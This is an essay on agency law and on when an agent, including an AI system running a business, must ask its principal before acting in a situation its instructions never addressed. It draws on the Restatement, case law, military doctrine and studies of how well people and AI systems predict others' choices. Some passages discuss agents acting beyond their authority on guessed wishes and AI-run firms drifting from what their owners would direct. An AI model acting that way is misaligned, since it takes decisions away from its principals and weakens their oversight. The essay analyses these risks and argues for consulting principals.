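# When an agent must ask before acting: the duty to seek instructions in situations its principals never addressed

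## Agents, principals and situations no instruction covers

An agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal, and under that person's control. Stockbrokers, shop managers and lawyers are agents, and companies have begun to put AI systems in similar roles. Agents work from instructions, but sooner or later they face a situation the instructions don't cover. The agent must then do what it thinks the principal would want, ask, or leave things as they are.

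Suppose that AI systems make nearly all the daily decisions at a food wholesaler. One of its customers, a small olive oil producer, keeps 400 cases in the wholesaler's warehouse. The producer has agreed to sell them to a grocery chain at $30 a case, and has told the wholesaler to keep the oil cool and release it to the chain when the money arrives. The wholesaler has sold oil for this producer before, but the producer set the price each time. During the night the chain becomes insolvent. In the morning the AI system that handles the account finds the insolvency notice and an offer from a second retailer, open until the end of the day, to buy all 400 cases at $27 each. The chain has not paid, so the oil stays in the warehouse for now, but nobody ever said what to do with it if the chain could not pay.

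### What makes someone an agent

American lawyers usually start from the Restatement (Third) of Agency. A Restatement sets out an area of the common law, the law judges make by deciding cases, as numbered rules. The American Law Institute (2025), which publishes the Restatements, writes them mainly for courts and describes them as reflecting the law as it stands or as a court might appropriately state it. They do not bind anyone by themselves, but *Restatements*, a library guide from Gonzaga University School of Law, explains that courts usually give them more weight than other secondary sources.

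Section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, in which one side owes the other loyalty. The relationship arises when the principal "manifests assent" (shows agreement, in words or by conduct) to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and "subject to the principal's control", and the agent agrees to do so.

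Control is the part of this definition that matters most when no instruction covers a situation. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) explains that control lasts as long as the relationship does, so the principal can give new instructions at any time. DeMott, who served as Reporter (chief drafter) for the Restatement, calls the agent an extension of the principal, and contrasts this with fiduciaries who act as substitutes and pursue someone's best interests on their own judgment. The US Supreme Court relied on the principal's right of control in *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013). The backers of a California ballot measure against same-sex marriage wanted to defend it on appeal after the state's officials had declined to, and described themselves as the state's agents. The Court disagreed, partly because the backers "answer to no one". People who act for the benefit of others are not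 agents unless someone has the right to direct them.

An instruction is anything the principal communicates to the agent about what to do or not do. An agent has actual authority to take an action that binds the principal when it reasonably believes the principal wishes it to take that action. Under section 2.01, the belief must fit what the principal has communicated and must be reasonable when the agent acts, which may be long after the principal spoke. The wholesaler clearly has actual authority to release the oil against payment. Whether it has authority to sell the oil to someone else for $27 is much less clear, because that depends on when an agent may infer a wish the principal never expressed.

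In the oil case, the wholesaler acts for the producer, and the AI system acts for the wholesaler's owners. In the ordinary technical sense, an AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, whether or not the law would treat it as an agent. Neither the producer's instructions to the wholesaler nor the owners' instructions to the AI system cover insolvent buyers.

### Why instructions are always incomplete

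DeMott describes the consent behind an agent's dealings with outsiders as an advance expression of the principal's will, rather than approval of each transaction. Consenting in advance is most of the point of having an agent, since a producer who had to approve the movement of every pallet would save little by using a wholesaler. But the producer must then consent without knowing what will happen.

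Longer instructions cover more cases, but they never cover all of them. Perhaps the producer should have written more, since buyers do become insolvent. But suppose the instructions had included the line "if the chain cannot pay, sell to someone else". The AI system would then need to know the lowest acceptable price, whether the new buyer may have credit, and whether it should split the lot. An answer to any of these would introduce new terms whose limits are unclear. Permission to give credit, for example, leaves open how long the credit may last and what financial standing the buyer needs.

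Principals can safely leave much unsaid because any sensible agent will fill it in. In *From the Bottom Up*, a study of how people carry out informal orders, Greenawalt (1997) gives the example of a parent who sends a child to their room for fifteen minutes. The parent does not want the child to stay there if a bear pushes in the window, but does not need to say so, and could not list every such exception. Too much detail can also overload an agent. Greenawalt remarks that good coaches avoid giving players too much to think about in a tense moment.

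So an instruction can settle a point without mentioning it. It is hard to distinguish this harmless silence from the silence in the oil case.

### Ambiguity, changed events, discretion and true gaps

Greenawalt gives an example from basketball. A team is three points ahead with twenty-four seconds left, and the coach tells the players not to shoot and to run out the clock. Then Cheryl, one of the players, is unguarded under the basket with a shot she almost never misses. Did the coach forbid it? Greenawalt imagines that a player had asked beforehand, and gives three replies the coach might have made. The coach might have said that no shot at all was allowed, or that a sure lay-up was fine. Or the coach might have said, "I wasn't thinking of those", and only then made up her mind.

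If either of the first two replies is true, the instruction was ambiguous. The coach had a definite wish, but her words did not show what it was. A slip of the pen is similar, as when an employer writes "3:00 a.m." and obviously means the afternoon. In the oil case, "release it when the money arrives" would be ambiguous if the chain had paid half the price on Monday and the producer had a firm view about part payments that its words did not reveal.

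If the true reply is "I wasn't thinking of those", Cheryl is in an unaddressed situation, meaning one for which the principal's instructions, fairly read, give no answer. Greenawalt discusses ambiguous and incomplete instructions together. The difference hardly matters for Cheryl, who has about a second to decide, but it matters a good deal to an agent with time to find out more. Someone who asks about an ambiguous instruction wants to learn what the principal already meant, and old messages or a colleague's memory may be enough to settle it. In an unaddressed situation, the principal has not made a decision yet and has to make one.

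A fair reading of an instruction takes past dealings into account, so an agent that has not checked them does not yet know whether it faces a gap. Greenawalt notes that if the coach had made clear in earlier games that "Don't shoot" never covers very easy shots, she would already have dealt with Cheryl's case. Similarly, if another of the producer's buyers had failed last year, and the producer had then said that in such cases the wholesaler should always take the best offer available, the AI system would find its answer in the file.

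An instruction that was clear when the principal gave it can also stop fitting the circumstances. Greenawalt takes an example from the legal scholar William Eskridge, in which a housekeeper, Kent, has orders from his employer, Georgia, to buy soup meat every Monday at a particular store. When the store burns down, Kent cannot follow the order literally, but he knows its purpose and goes to another store. Later, Georgia writes that she wants the children to eat food low in cholesterol, and a butcher tells Kent that soup meat is full of it. Kent could still follow the original order, but that would go against what Georgia has since said she wants, so he buys chicken instead.

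If the producer's instruction had been "deliver on Thursday, payment in thirty days", the buyer's insolvency would have made it out of date. The AI system could still have sent the oil, but the producer would probably never have received most of its money. The actual instruction, to release the oil on payment, is unaffected by the insolvency but doesn't cover resale.

The boundary between an overtaken instruction and an unaddressed situation is not perfectly sharp. Once the store has burned down, Kent may have two others to choose from, and Georgia may never have expressed a preference between them. Greenawalt points out that Kent can truthfully say he did not disobey, whichever store he picks. The fire made one instruction impossible to follow and raised a question Georgia had never considered.

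Finally, a principal may be silent because the choice belongs to the agent. Blooloop's *Andon Market* reports that Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and let an AI agent named Luna "do whatever it wanted with it". Luna designed the shop, posted job listings and interviewed applicants by phone. A grant that broad seems to cover hiring, whether or not Andon Labs mentioned it, so there was no gap in Luna's instructions on that point. But the grant probably would not cover taking out a large loan in the company's name.

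Discretion often comes with the job, without an explicit grant. Greenawalt observes that the more both sides regard the subordinate as the expert, the freer the subordinate is to use their own judgment where no specific instruction forbids it. If Georgia and Kent both consider the choice of store Kent's business, Georgia has nothing to decide after the fire. But they may not agree about this. Greenawalt thinks modest disagreements about the subordinate's role can last a very long time, which seems right and rather worrying. An agent may take silence to mean "use your judgment" while the principal assumes the agent would have asked, and neither has any reason to bring it up as long as nothing goes visibly wrong.

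None of this authorizes the AI system at the wholesaler to act without asking. The producer's instructions are clear and can still be followed, but they don't address this situation, and the producer has always kept pricing decisions for itself.

### Acting, asking and holding still

The AI system can act on the producer's inferred wishes, meaning what it reasonably concludes the producer would want now, even though the producer never said so. It might accept the second retailer's offer, reasoning that a business content with $30 yesterday would rather have $27 today than an unsold lot. That could well be correct, but the producer could also have another buyer waiting at $32, in which case the sale costs the producer $2,000.

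The agent can ask the producer what to do. Sending a message is easy, but the producer has to read it, think and reply, and may not manage this before the offer lapses. The oil sits in the warehouse in the meantime, so asking usually means waiting before acting. A sensible agent would try to reduce the harm from waiting, for instance by asking the second retailer for one more day.

The AI system can also wait and tell nobody. This is as much a decision as selling would be, even though it looks cautious. Suppose the offer lapses and the oil sells three weeks later for $25 a case. The producer has lost $800 compared with the offer it never heard about, plus three weeks of storage. It may also have kept spending in the belief that $12,000 was on its way. Waiting is sometimes a good choice, for example if the second retailer's offer had stood open for a month and a day's delay would have cost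 the producer almost nothing.

Agents have a self-interested reason not to act, because inaction is easier to excuse. Greenawalt suggests that the coach may be less angry with Cheryl for passing up a shot the coach wanted than for taking one the coach did not want, since Cheryl can say that she was following orders. Greenawalt is not sure of this, and imagines a coach who replies, "Of course I didn't mean you should pass up an easy lay-up." How easily Cheryl can excuse her choice does not affect whether the shot would help the team win.

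### Organizations that AI systems run

An AI-run organization is a firm, agency or military unit in which AI systems make most operating decisions for human principals. The wholesaler is invented, but real businesses have moved in this direction. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Andon Labs began with a single machine at the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic. An AI agent was meant to run the business with no human input, and within about a year Andon Labs had AI-run stores and cafés. In November 2026 Skyfall AI launched Steve-001, an AI system that runs three businesses Skyfall had bought. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that one business had increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, while another's was still 3% below its level at purchase.

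Revenue is a poor guide to whether such a business is doing what its owners want, because a firm can grow quickly by methods its owners would have forbidden or shrink while following their directions exactly. Drift is a lasting departure of an organization's conduct from what its human principals direct or would direct. An occasional bad sale is not drift, because the departure must be lasting. The definition includes what principals "would direct" because in unaddressed situations they have given no direction to depart from. A failure to ask is at most evidence of drift, since an AI agent that never asks may still guess its principals' wishes correctly.

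In an ordinary firm, a colleague or manager who notices an odd decision can object to it, even if the person who made it never asked anyone. Where AI systems make most decisions and few humans see them, a question from an AI agent may be the only way its principals learn there was anything to decide.

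## When an agent may act on what the principal would want

Agents constantly act on wishes their principals never expressed, and could hardly do their jobs otherwise. A driver who agrees to take a package across the country will buy gasoline on the way, though the principal never mentioned it. Selling the olive oil at $27 would also mean acting on an unexpressed wish, but few people would think the two cases alike. American agency law distinguishes them by what a reasonable agent would understand the principal to be trying to achieve.

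### Necessary and incidental acts

Under section 2.01 of the Restatement, actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wishes. Section 2.02 sets out how to judge that belief. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a law-school text, reproduces section 2.02 and explains it with the gasoline example.

An agent may take any action "designated or implied" in what the principal has communicated. It may also perform acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. A driver told to deliver a package has express authority to deliver it and implied authority to buy gasoline for the trip. Both are actual authority, so the delivery and the purchase both bind the principal.

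To apply the rule, an agent has to interpret the principal's words. If the agent knows what the principal means by them, that meaning governs, even if nobody else would read them that way. If the agent doesn't know what the principal means, it must read the words as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context. That context includes the agent's fiduciary duty and any circumstances the agent has notice of. An agent has notice of a fact if it knows the fact, or knows of circumstances that would lead a reasonable person to inquire.

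The agent must also interpret the principal's objectives in a way that fits what the principal has communicated and what a reasonable person would infer from the circumstances that created the agency. Without this limit, an agent could describe almost any objective so broadly that it would justify anything. The olive oil producer wants to make money, and selling the oil for $27 a case would do that. But the producer told the wholesaler to keep the oil cool and release it on payment, not to make money by whatever means seemed best. Repairing the cooling unit is incidental to those orders, but choosing a new buyer and price probably isn't.

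Open Casebook gives examples, adapted from the Restatement, about Paul and his agent Adam. Paul asks Adam to auction his hand-painted figurines, and Adam may accept bids, since an auction would be pointless without them. Paul then hires Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books, and Adam may sign the purchase agreement, since signing a contract is part of buying the books. But suppose the seller is an old enemy of Paul's from school, and has slipped in a clause that sends any claim over the bullying Paul suffered to private arbitration. Adam has no authority to agree to that clause, because buying books doesn't involve giving up a trial over something unrelated.

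In *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina* (2018), a lawyer who handled a client's tax and estate planning signed an arbitration agreement included in a hospital admission form. The court held that the lawyer lacked authority to sign it. Both agents signed a standard document without much thought, as people in their position often do, but the document went beyond their job.

Under section 2.02, all this is judged as of the time "when the agent determines how to act". An agent therefore can't rely on a reading that was reasonable in January if something it has learned since makes that reading unreasonable in June. Hindsight doesn't count against the agent either. Suppose the producer had told the wholesaler to take the best offer available if a buyer failed, and the wholesaler sold at $27 after a sensible search. The sale would still be authorized even if someone offered $32 the next morning.

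These rules are fairly uniform across the United States. DeMott notes in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* that seven states have codified many general agency doctrines, and that courts there often reach the same results as courts applying the common law.

### Acting as the principal would have acted

Where its instructions leave a gap, a reasonable agent could still try to do either what is best for the principal or what the principal would have done. These aims usually lead to the same action, but not when the agent thinks the principal is wrong.

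DeMott argues that the agent should aim to act as the principal would have acted, and that the principal's known preferences bind the agent even when the agent thinks they are mistaken. This follows from her view of an agent as an extension of the principal. If the agent could override preferences it considered foolish, the agent's judgment would replace the principal's.

In one of DeMott's examples, the manager of a menagerie has been told to "buy no more horses". Suppose a fine mare comes up for sale at half her value. The manager may be right that the owner would profit from buying her, but can't buy her, knowing that the owner doesn't want another horse. The manager can still telephone the owner and argue for the purchase.

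A zebra would be more difficult. If the owner said to stop buying horses because the stable is full, buying a zebra would obey the instruction's wording but defeat its purpose, since a zebra also needs a stall. If the owner finds horses dull, the owner may welcome a zebra. The manager can decide if the owner's reason is known. Otherwise the instruction is ambiguous, and the manager has a reason to ask.

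A principal's preferences can bind an agent even if the principal never gave them as instructions. Suppose the owner has left the choice of reptiles to the manager, who could draw large crowds with a pair of cobras but knows that the owner has a horror of venomous snakes. The instructions don't exclude cobras, but the manager can't reasonably believe that the owner wants them. Or suppose the manager has orders to sell an elephant and knows that the owner would like a particular zoo to have it, but a circus offers more. A fiduciary whose task was to maximize the value of the menagerie might have to accept the circus's offer, but an agent who knows that the owner cares more about the zoo than about the difference in price should sell to the zoo.

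In the cases so far, the agent has known enough to infer correctly what the principal would want. DeMott also imagines a patrol that comes across an unguarded enemy general during secret peace talks. Suppose the patrol's orders don't mention generals. In an ordinary war, nearly any commander would want the general seized, and the soldiers would have excellent grounds for inferring this. But a capture might wreck the talks. If the soldiers have no hint of the talks, they could quite reasonably but wrongly believe that their commander wants the general captured.

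The test in section 2.02 would favor an ordinary agent in this position, because the test depends on what the agent had notice of when it acted. This protects the agent but not the peace talks. Principals often know things that their agents don't, sometimes for good reasons, and an agent cannot detect this by thinking harder about its instructions.

### Readings that favor the agent

Suppose the producer tells the wholesaler to "sell to any buyer at $27 or more". The wholesaler buys the oil for itself at $27 and resells it the same week at $31. Read literally, the instruction allows this, since the wholesaler is a buyer and has paid the minimum price.

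An agent may not interpret an instruction to sell to "any buyer" as permission to buy for itself unless the principal consents. DeMott describes the agent's fiduciary duty as a benchmark for interpreting the principal's instructions, and section 2.02 includes that duty in the context the agent must consider. The producer agreed to let the wholesaler act on the producer's behalf, so a reasonable person would not take "any buyer" to include the wholesaler, whose job was to get the producer a good price.

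There is also a practical reason for the rule. An agent that fills a gap has to infer what the principal would want, and the principal usually can't see how it did so. If some answers benefit the agent more than others, the agent may favor them without noticing. Checking each inference for bias afterwards would be very difficult, so the rule excludes readings that benefit the agent unless the principal has agreed to them.

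DeMott gives the example of front-running, in which a commodities broker trades for its own account ahead of a customer's order. The broker is then competing with its principal, which breaches the duty of loyalty unless the principal consents. A large enough trade can also move the market price and give the customer a worse deal. The broker gets more from the relationship than the commission the customer agreed to pay.

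A principal can consent in advance, through a contract. According to DeMott, people who consign art to an auction house commonly sign agreements that let the house cancel a sale if it decides in good faith that it may be liable to the purchaser, for example because the catalog named the wrong artist. The house may do this against the consignor's instructions and to the consignor's loss. In *Greenwood v. Koven* (1995), a federal court in New York required that the house at least believe the sale could expose it to liability. Similarly, a broker that lends money to a client may use its rights as a lender to sell the client's securities when the account falls below the agreed margin.

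When an AI system handles the producer's account, the commission goes to the wholesaler that owns the system, not to the system itself. If the wholesaler's owners have set the system to free up warehouse space quickly, it may well tend to conclude that producers would want a quick sale. This bias would come from the agent's side of the relationship, whether or not the system has any interests.

### Departures that do no harm

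Greenawalt takes a more forgiving view than DeMott of departures that are well meant and harmless. Suppose Kent, the housekeeper told to buy soup meat at a particular store, buys the same meat at the same price elsewhere because the queue is shorter. If the point of Georgia's instruction was to get soup meat, it is hard to say what she has lost.

DeMott's account leads to a stricter answer, because the principal's control is part of what makes the relationship an agency. It was up to Georgia to choose the store, whether or not she had a private reason for her choice, such as a debt to the owner. On this view, Kent has taken over her decision even if the soup is identical.

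The patrol is a good reason to side with DeMott on what agents should do. People can safely judge an act harmless only afterwards, with all the facts. When Kent decides to switch stores, he only believes that the switch is harmless, and soldiers who seized the general would believe the same of the seizure. Greenawalt's view is more persuasive about blame. Kent had no authority to switch stores, but he can still deserve little or no blame for it. It would be odd to treat him as disloyal for choosing a shorter queue, and a sensible employer probably wouldn't.

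Neither view helps an agent much in a situation its principal never addressed, because there is no instruction to depart from. But the disagreement affects how readily the agent should act on a guess about what the principal would want. An agent that thinks good intentions and a good result are enough will tend to act, while one that thinks the decision belongs to the principal will want better evidence of what the principal would decide.

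### Mission command

Armed forces have long thought about this problem, since orders go out of date quickly in battle and asking for new ones can be slow or impossible. The U.S. Army's *ADRP 6-0* (2012) traces its mission command approach to the German idea of *Auftragstaktik* (roughly, "mission-type tactics"). German officers and noncommissioned officers had a duty to do whatever the situation required, "as they personally saw it".

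The American version ties subordinates more closely to the commander. In 2012 the U.S. Army defined mission command as the use of mission orders to enable "disciplined initiative within the commander's intent". The commander's intent is, roughly, a statement of the operation's purpose and the result the commander wants. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1-1, Mission Command* applies disciplined initiative to cases where "existing orders no longer fit the situation" and to unforeseen threats and opportunities. The Army revised its definition in 2019. The U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* reports that mission command now "decentralizes execution appropriate to the situation", so subordinates' freedom depends on the circumstances.

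The Lightning Press' *Mission Command*, a commercial guide to the Army's manual, explains the reasoning. Subordinate leaders often understand a battle better than their superiors do. The enemy may behave unexpectedly, a route may become impassable, or a unit may use up its supplies too fast. If subordinate leaders had to wait for new orders each time, they would miss opportunities that last only minutes.

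Mission command is consistent with DeMott's account, although it may seem to let soldiers use their own judgment where civilian agents must defer. A commander who practices it has told subordinates in advance to fill gaps in their orders, and what purpose their decisions should serve. In the Restatement's terms, the commander has communicated a wish that they act. An officer who finds the planned bridge destroyed and crosses the river elsewhere is doing what the commander asked.

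The doctrine therefore does not allow an agent to guess when its principal has said nothing of the kind. A principal in business could adopt it, though. The olive oil producer might have written, "I need cash by the end of the month, and would rather take a low price than hold stock." The AI system would then have a strong case for selling at $27, instead of having to guess how the producer weighs cash against price.

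The secret peace talks are a problem for mission command too. The Air Force asks commanders and subordinates to create a shared understanding of the mission, with timely feedback in both directions, but a commander who must keep the talks secret can't fully share that understanding. The commander could still protect the talks without revealing them by ordering patrols not to seize senior officers without permission, but only if the commander thinks of this beforehand.

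### How well people predict each other's choices

Everything so far depends on agents being able to tell what their principals would want. Some of the best evidence on whether they can comes from medicine. When patients can't make decisions, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a close relative. Under the substituted judgment standard, the surrogate must choose what the patient would have chosen, which is very close to what DeMott asks of agents.

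Researchers test surrogates with hypothetical cases. A patient might be asked whether they would want doctors to restart their heart if a stroke had left them in a coma, unable to breathe without a machine and unlikely to wake. The surrogate independently predicts the patient's answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) pooled 16 such studies, covering 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired responses. Surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did better than the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question, but were still wrong in about one case in three.

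Surrogates whom the patients had picked themselves did no better than relatives assigned by default. Surprisingly, talking about treatment beforehand didn't help either. More recent research has mostly found the same. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, reviews this literature and describes only one apparent effect of such conversations, which is that surrogates become less likely to answer that they don't know. If that is right, the conversations made surrogates more willing to guess without making their guesses better.

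*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) compares surrogates with a crude rule based on what most Americans say they want. Using only the patient's medical condition, the rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. On the scenarios that allowed a comparison, surrogates who knew the patient personally were right 78.4% of the time, no better than the rule's 78.5%. Both figures are above the earlier 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.

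One possible reason is that people assume others are like themselves. For *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) asked 153 people in romantic relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. Participants predicted that their partner would choose much as they had. Couples often have similar values, so predicting this way isn't always a mistake, but it is a poor method for anyone who acts for a stranger.

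The medical results are a better guide to decisions where reasonable principals differ and the agent has little to go on besides general acquaintance than to routine business decisions. Most people have never had to decide whether to refuse a ventilator, and may not have a settled view. A company that sells olive oil has sold it many times before and, other things being equal, prefers more money to less. The medical results therefore don't show that business agents misjudge their principals a third of the time.

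### How well AI systems predict a person's choices

An AI system might predict a person's wishes better than a relative can, because it can draw on far more records than a relative can remember. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographic facts, another on the kind of data found in health records, and a third on richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted people's wishes better than their partners did, but the best accuracy was only 70.6%.

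*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) trained on the patient's own writings, which Starke and colleagues did not do. Earp and colleagues had not finished and formally tested a detailed prototype. They also point out that nobody can check predictions about incapacitated patients directly, because the patient can't answer, may die, and may have changed their mind by the time they recover. Most other principals can tell their agents afterwards whether a guess was correct, so agents outside medicine can measure their error rates.

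*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) reports the test closest to ordinary agency. In it, 267 Americans chose between lotteries in 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in 13 similar pairs, with real money at stake. They then made the new choices themselves. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 matched 74% of these choices when given the person's earlier ones, and 71% when given only the written instructions. The gap was small but statistically significant, and held across questions of differing difficulty.

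Ellis and Huang found that two past choices were as useful as a whole set of written instructions. They attribute this mainly to the difficulty of putting preferences into words, since instructions written by an AI system did about as well as the choice data. But about a quarter of participants got better results from their own instructions than from their past choices. When asked which of the two their agent should use, participants did not pick the more accurate one significantly more often than chance. So even a principal who wants to help the agent guess well may not know how.

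Researchers have also built "digital twins", language models given extensive information about one person and asked to answer as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave each twin its human's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on both the humans and the twins. They scored accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the human's, so answering 6 when the human answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. Random answers score 0.629 on this measure, which makes all the other scores look more impressive than they are.

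The twins scored 0.748. Models given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and models given no information about the person scored 0.734. The correlation between the twins' and humans' answers, which measures how well the twins predicted who would score higher than whom, averaged about 0.20. This was weak, though slightly higher than the 0.145 for models given only demographic facts.

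Other results are more encouraging. Kinzinger and Hartmann (*Synthetic Personalities*, 2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 unseen questions. The best versions reached an accuracy of 78.8% and a correlation of 0.59, and more information about a person generally helped. They also summarize work by Park and colleagues, who built twins from two-hour interviews. Those twins predicted people's answers to a general social survey 83% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later, and 66% as accurately in economic games.

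Kinzinger and Hartmann's twins did much better than Peng's. There may be several reasons, since the models and the questions differed. One may be that Kinzinger and Hartmann tested their twins on held-back questions from the same survey that supplied the twins' information, while Peng and colleagues invented new studies. Predicting a person's answer is presumably easier when the question resembles ones they have already answered. If so, accuracy will tend to be lowest in situations unlike anything the principal has dealt with before.

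A model can also predict well on average without telling people apart. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality scores, found that many models' predictions stayed close to the population average regardless of what information they had about the individual. Such a model will be roughly right about most people and badly wrong about unusual ones. An agent that works this way would serve a typical principal well, but would have no sign that its principal was unusual.

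AI systems can also give too much weight to what people say. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Words or Deeds?*, had eight language models predict whether 42 people would cooperate in a repeated game in which they could talk before each round. Access to the conversation raised the models' accuracy from 76% to 95% in rounds where the person kept their word, but lowered it from 65% to 17% in rounds where the person broke it. These people had a reason to mislead their opponent, which a principal rarely has with its own agent. For the wholesaler, the result is more relevant to how far to trust a retailer that promises to pay on Friday.

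Newer models will probably improve on these figures, but people's inconsistency limits how accurately an agent can predict their answers. If a principal would answer differently next week, no amount of data will let an agent predict both answers. The problem is worse when the principal has not yet decided, as with the coach who hadn't been thinking of easy lay-ups.

Section 2.02 does not set a minimum accuracy for an agent's guesses, and a single percentage would make little sense. Whether an agent can infer what its principal wants depends on how much principals differ on the point in question. Nearly every producer would want the wholesaler to repair the cooling unit, so the AI system can infer this without knowing anything about the producer. But whether this producer would take $27 today depends on how badly it needs cash and whether it has another buyer, and what most olive oil producers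 would do is weak evidence of either.

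## When an agent must ask first

The AI system at the wholesaler can't tell whether the olive oil producer would accept $27 a case, but it could send a message to ask. English courts were once quite lenient with agents who guessed instead of asking, provided that the guess was a fair reading of the principal's words. They have become less lenient, partly because asking is now easy. Several civil codes go further and normally require the agent to ask and wait before it departs from an instruction.

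### Fair readings of an unclear order

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided the leading case, *Ireland v Livingston*, in 1872. Livingston, a merchant, had ordered 500 tons of sugar through commission agents, writing that 50 tons more or less would not matter if it helped them find a suitable ship. The agents bought and shipped 400 tons, and Livingston refused to take it. He had presumably wanted a single cargo of between 450 and 550 tons. But his order could also fairly be read to allow 400 tons, and the court held that the agents had carried it out. If an order has two fair readings and the agent honestly acts on one of them, the principal can't reject the result because he meant the other.

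The rule puts the risk of unclear wording on the person who chose the words. American courts have adopted it too. A North Carolina court applied it to an agent whose principal had given him the ambiguous instruction to "sit in and plug for us" at a meeting of creditors.

The agent's reading of the instructions must be fair. In *Bertram v Godfray* (1830), an agent had undertaken to sell some stock when the price was 85 or over. The court held that he had to sell once it reached 85 and could not wait for it to go higher.

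*Ireland v Livingston* protects an agent who picks one of two meanings the words can have, so it does not by itself help an agent in a situation the instructions don't address. "Release it when the money arrives" cannot be read to include selling the oil to somebody else. But in *Majeed v. Weiss et al* (1921), the Supreme Court of Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, extended the rule partway toward situations that instructions leave out.

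Samuel Weiss, a London merchant, did business in Asia through a 24-year-old agent, Gordon Bonas. In April 1916 Bonas sent him an offer of 150 tons of coconut oil, which arrived during the Easter holidays, when nobody in London was buying. Weiss cabled back: "Oil holidays. You cable Alim renew." Alim was the seller, in Colombo. Weiss wanted Bonas to get the offer renewed so that Weiss could look for a buyer. Bonas did not understand the cable, so he forwarded it to the seller and asked what it meant. The seller presumed that Weiss wanted a new offer. Bonas then accepted 150 tons at £57 10s. a ton, possibly before the seller's answer reached him. Weiss refused to confirm the purchase.

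Chief Justice Bertram conceded that the cable was not ambiguous and, read strictly, contained no direction to buy. He held Weiss to the contract anyway, partly because an agent might reasonably think that a direction to renew the offer implied a direction to accept it. He called this a logical step beyond the earlier cases, but it seems a rather large one, because Bonas added an order that Weiss had never given, whereas Livingston's agents chose between two meanings of an order.

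It is also odd that Bonas put his question to the seller, when only Weiss knew what the cable meant. Bonas could easily have asked Weiss before buying, since Weiss's refusal came back within about a day after Bonas cabled London to report the purchase. But the dispute was between Weiss and the seller, who had good reason to think that Bonas could buy for Weiss, so the court did not have to decide what Bonas owed to Weiss.

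### When the agent can see the problem

The English Court of Appeal came closer to that question in *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983). Indian buyers had bought cloves from sellers in Singapore using a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents the right documents. The buyers then heard that the ship and its cargo were lost, and persuaded an Indian court to forbid Punjab and Sind Bank from paying. European Asian Bank sued it in England for the money.

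Lord Justice Robert Goff accepted that an agent will normally expect to act on its instructions without further inquiry. But he thought that if an ambiguity is "patent on the face of the document", the agent may well have to get clarification from the principal before acting, "if time permits". He added that modern communications, which in 1983 meant the telephone and telex, made this all the more reasonable.

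So an agent can rely on its own reading of an unclear order only if it was reasonable not to ask. Goff said only that this "may well be right", and he did not say how plain an ambiguity must be or how much time is enough. Bonas would probably have failed Goff's test, because he had asked someone what the cable meant and so can hardly have thought it clear.

Goff was discussing unclear instructions, but an agent who can see that its instructions don't address a situation has at least as weak a case for acting without asking as one who can see that they have two possible meanings. The AI system at the wholesaler can see that the producer's orders don't cover an insolvent buyer.

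### Banks that must check before paying

In 2023, the UK Supreme Court explained the duty more fully in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*. Fraudsters had tricked Mrs Philipp into sending large sums to accounts in the United Arab Emirates that she believed were safe. She gave the bank her instructions in person. She later argued that Barclays should have refused to pay while it had reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

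When a bank makes a payment for a customer, it acts as the customer's agent. Lord Leggatt held that the bank's duty of care matters only where an instruction is unclear, its validity is in doubt, or it leaves the bank some choice about how to carry it out. Mrs Philipp's instructions were clear and certainly hers, so the bank's job was to carry them out promptly.

Lord Leggatt contrasted this with a case from the 1920s, in which a customer named Hilton telegraphed his bank to stop a cheque. Hilton gave the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number, and the bank paid it. The Court of Appeal held that the bank should have asked him about the mismatch first. The House of Lords disagreed about the facts and found no breach, but nobody doubted that a bank can owe a duty to ask.

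A bank that has reasonable grounds to think a customer's signatory is stealing from the customer must also check before it pays. Lawyers say such a bank is "put on inquiry". Customers do not give signatories authority to steal from them, so the bank no longer knows whether the customer has ordered the payment. Lord Leggatt compared this situation to a patently ambiguous instruction. In either case, a bank that pays without checking breaches its duty of care and acts outside its authority.

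The court left open one further possibility, raised by an Australian judge in *Ryan v Bank of New South Wales* (1978). The judge imagined a carrier told to leave goods on a particular loading platform at a factory. The carrier arrives to find the factory on fire and the platform about to burn, and nobody would expect the carrier to leave the goods there. He concluded that a bank should hold back if a reasonable banker would know that the customer, knowing what the bank knows, would not want the order carried out.

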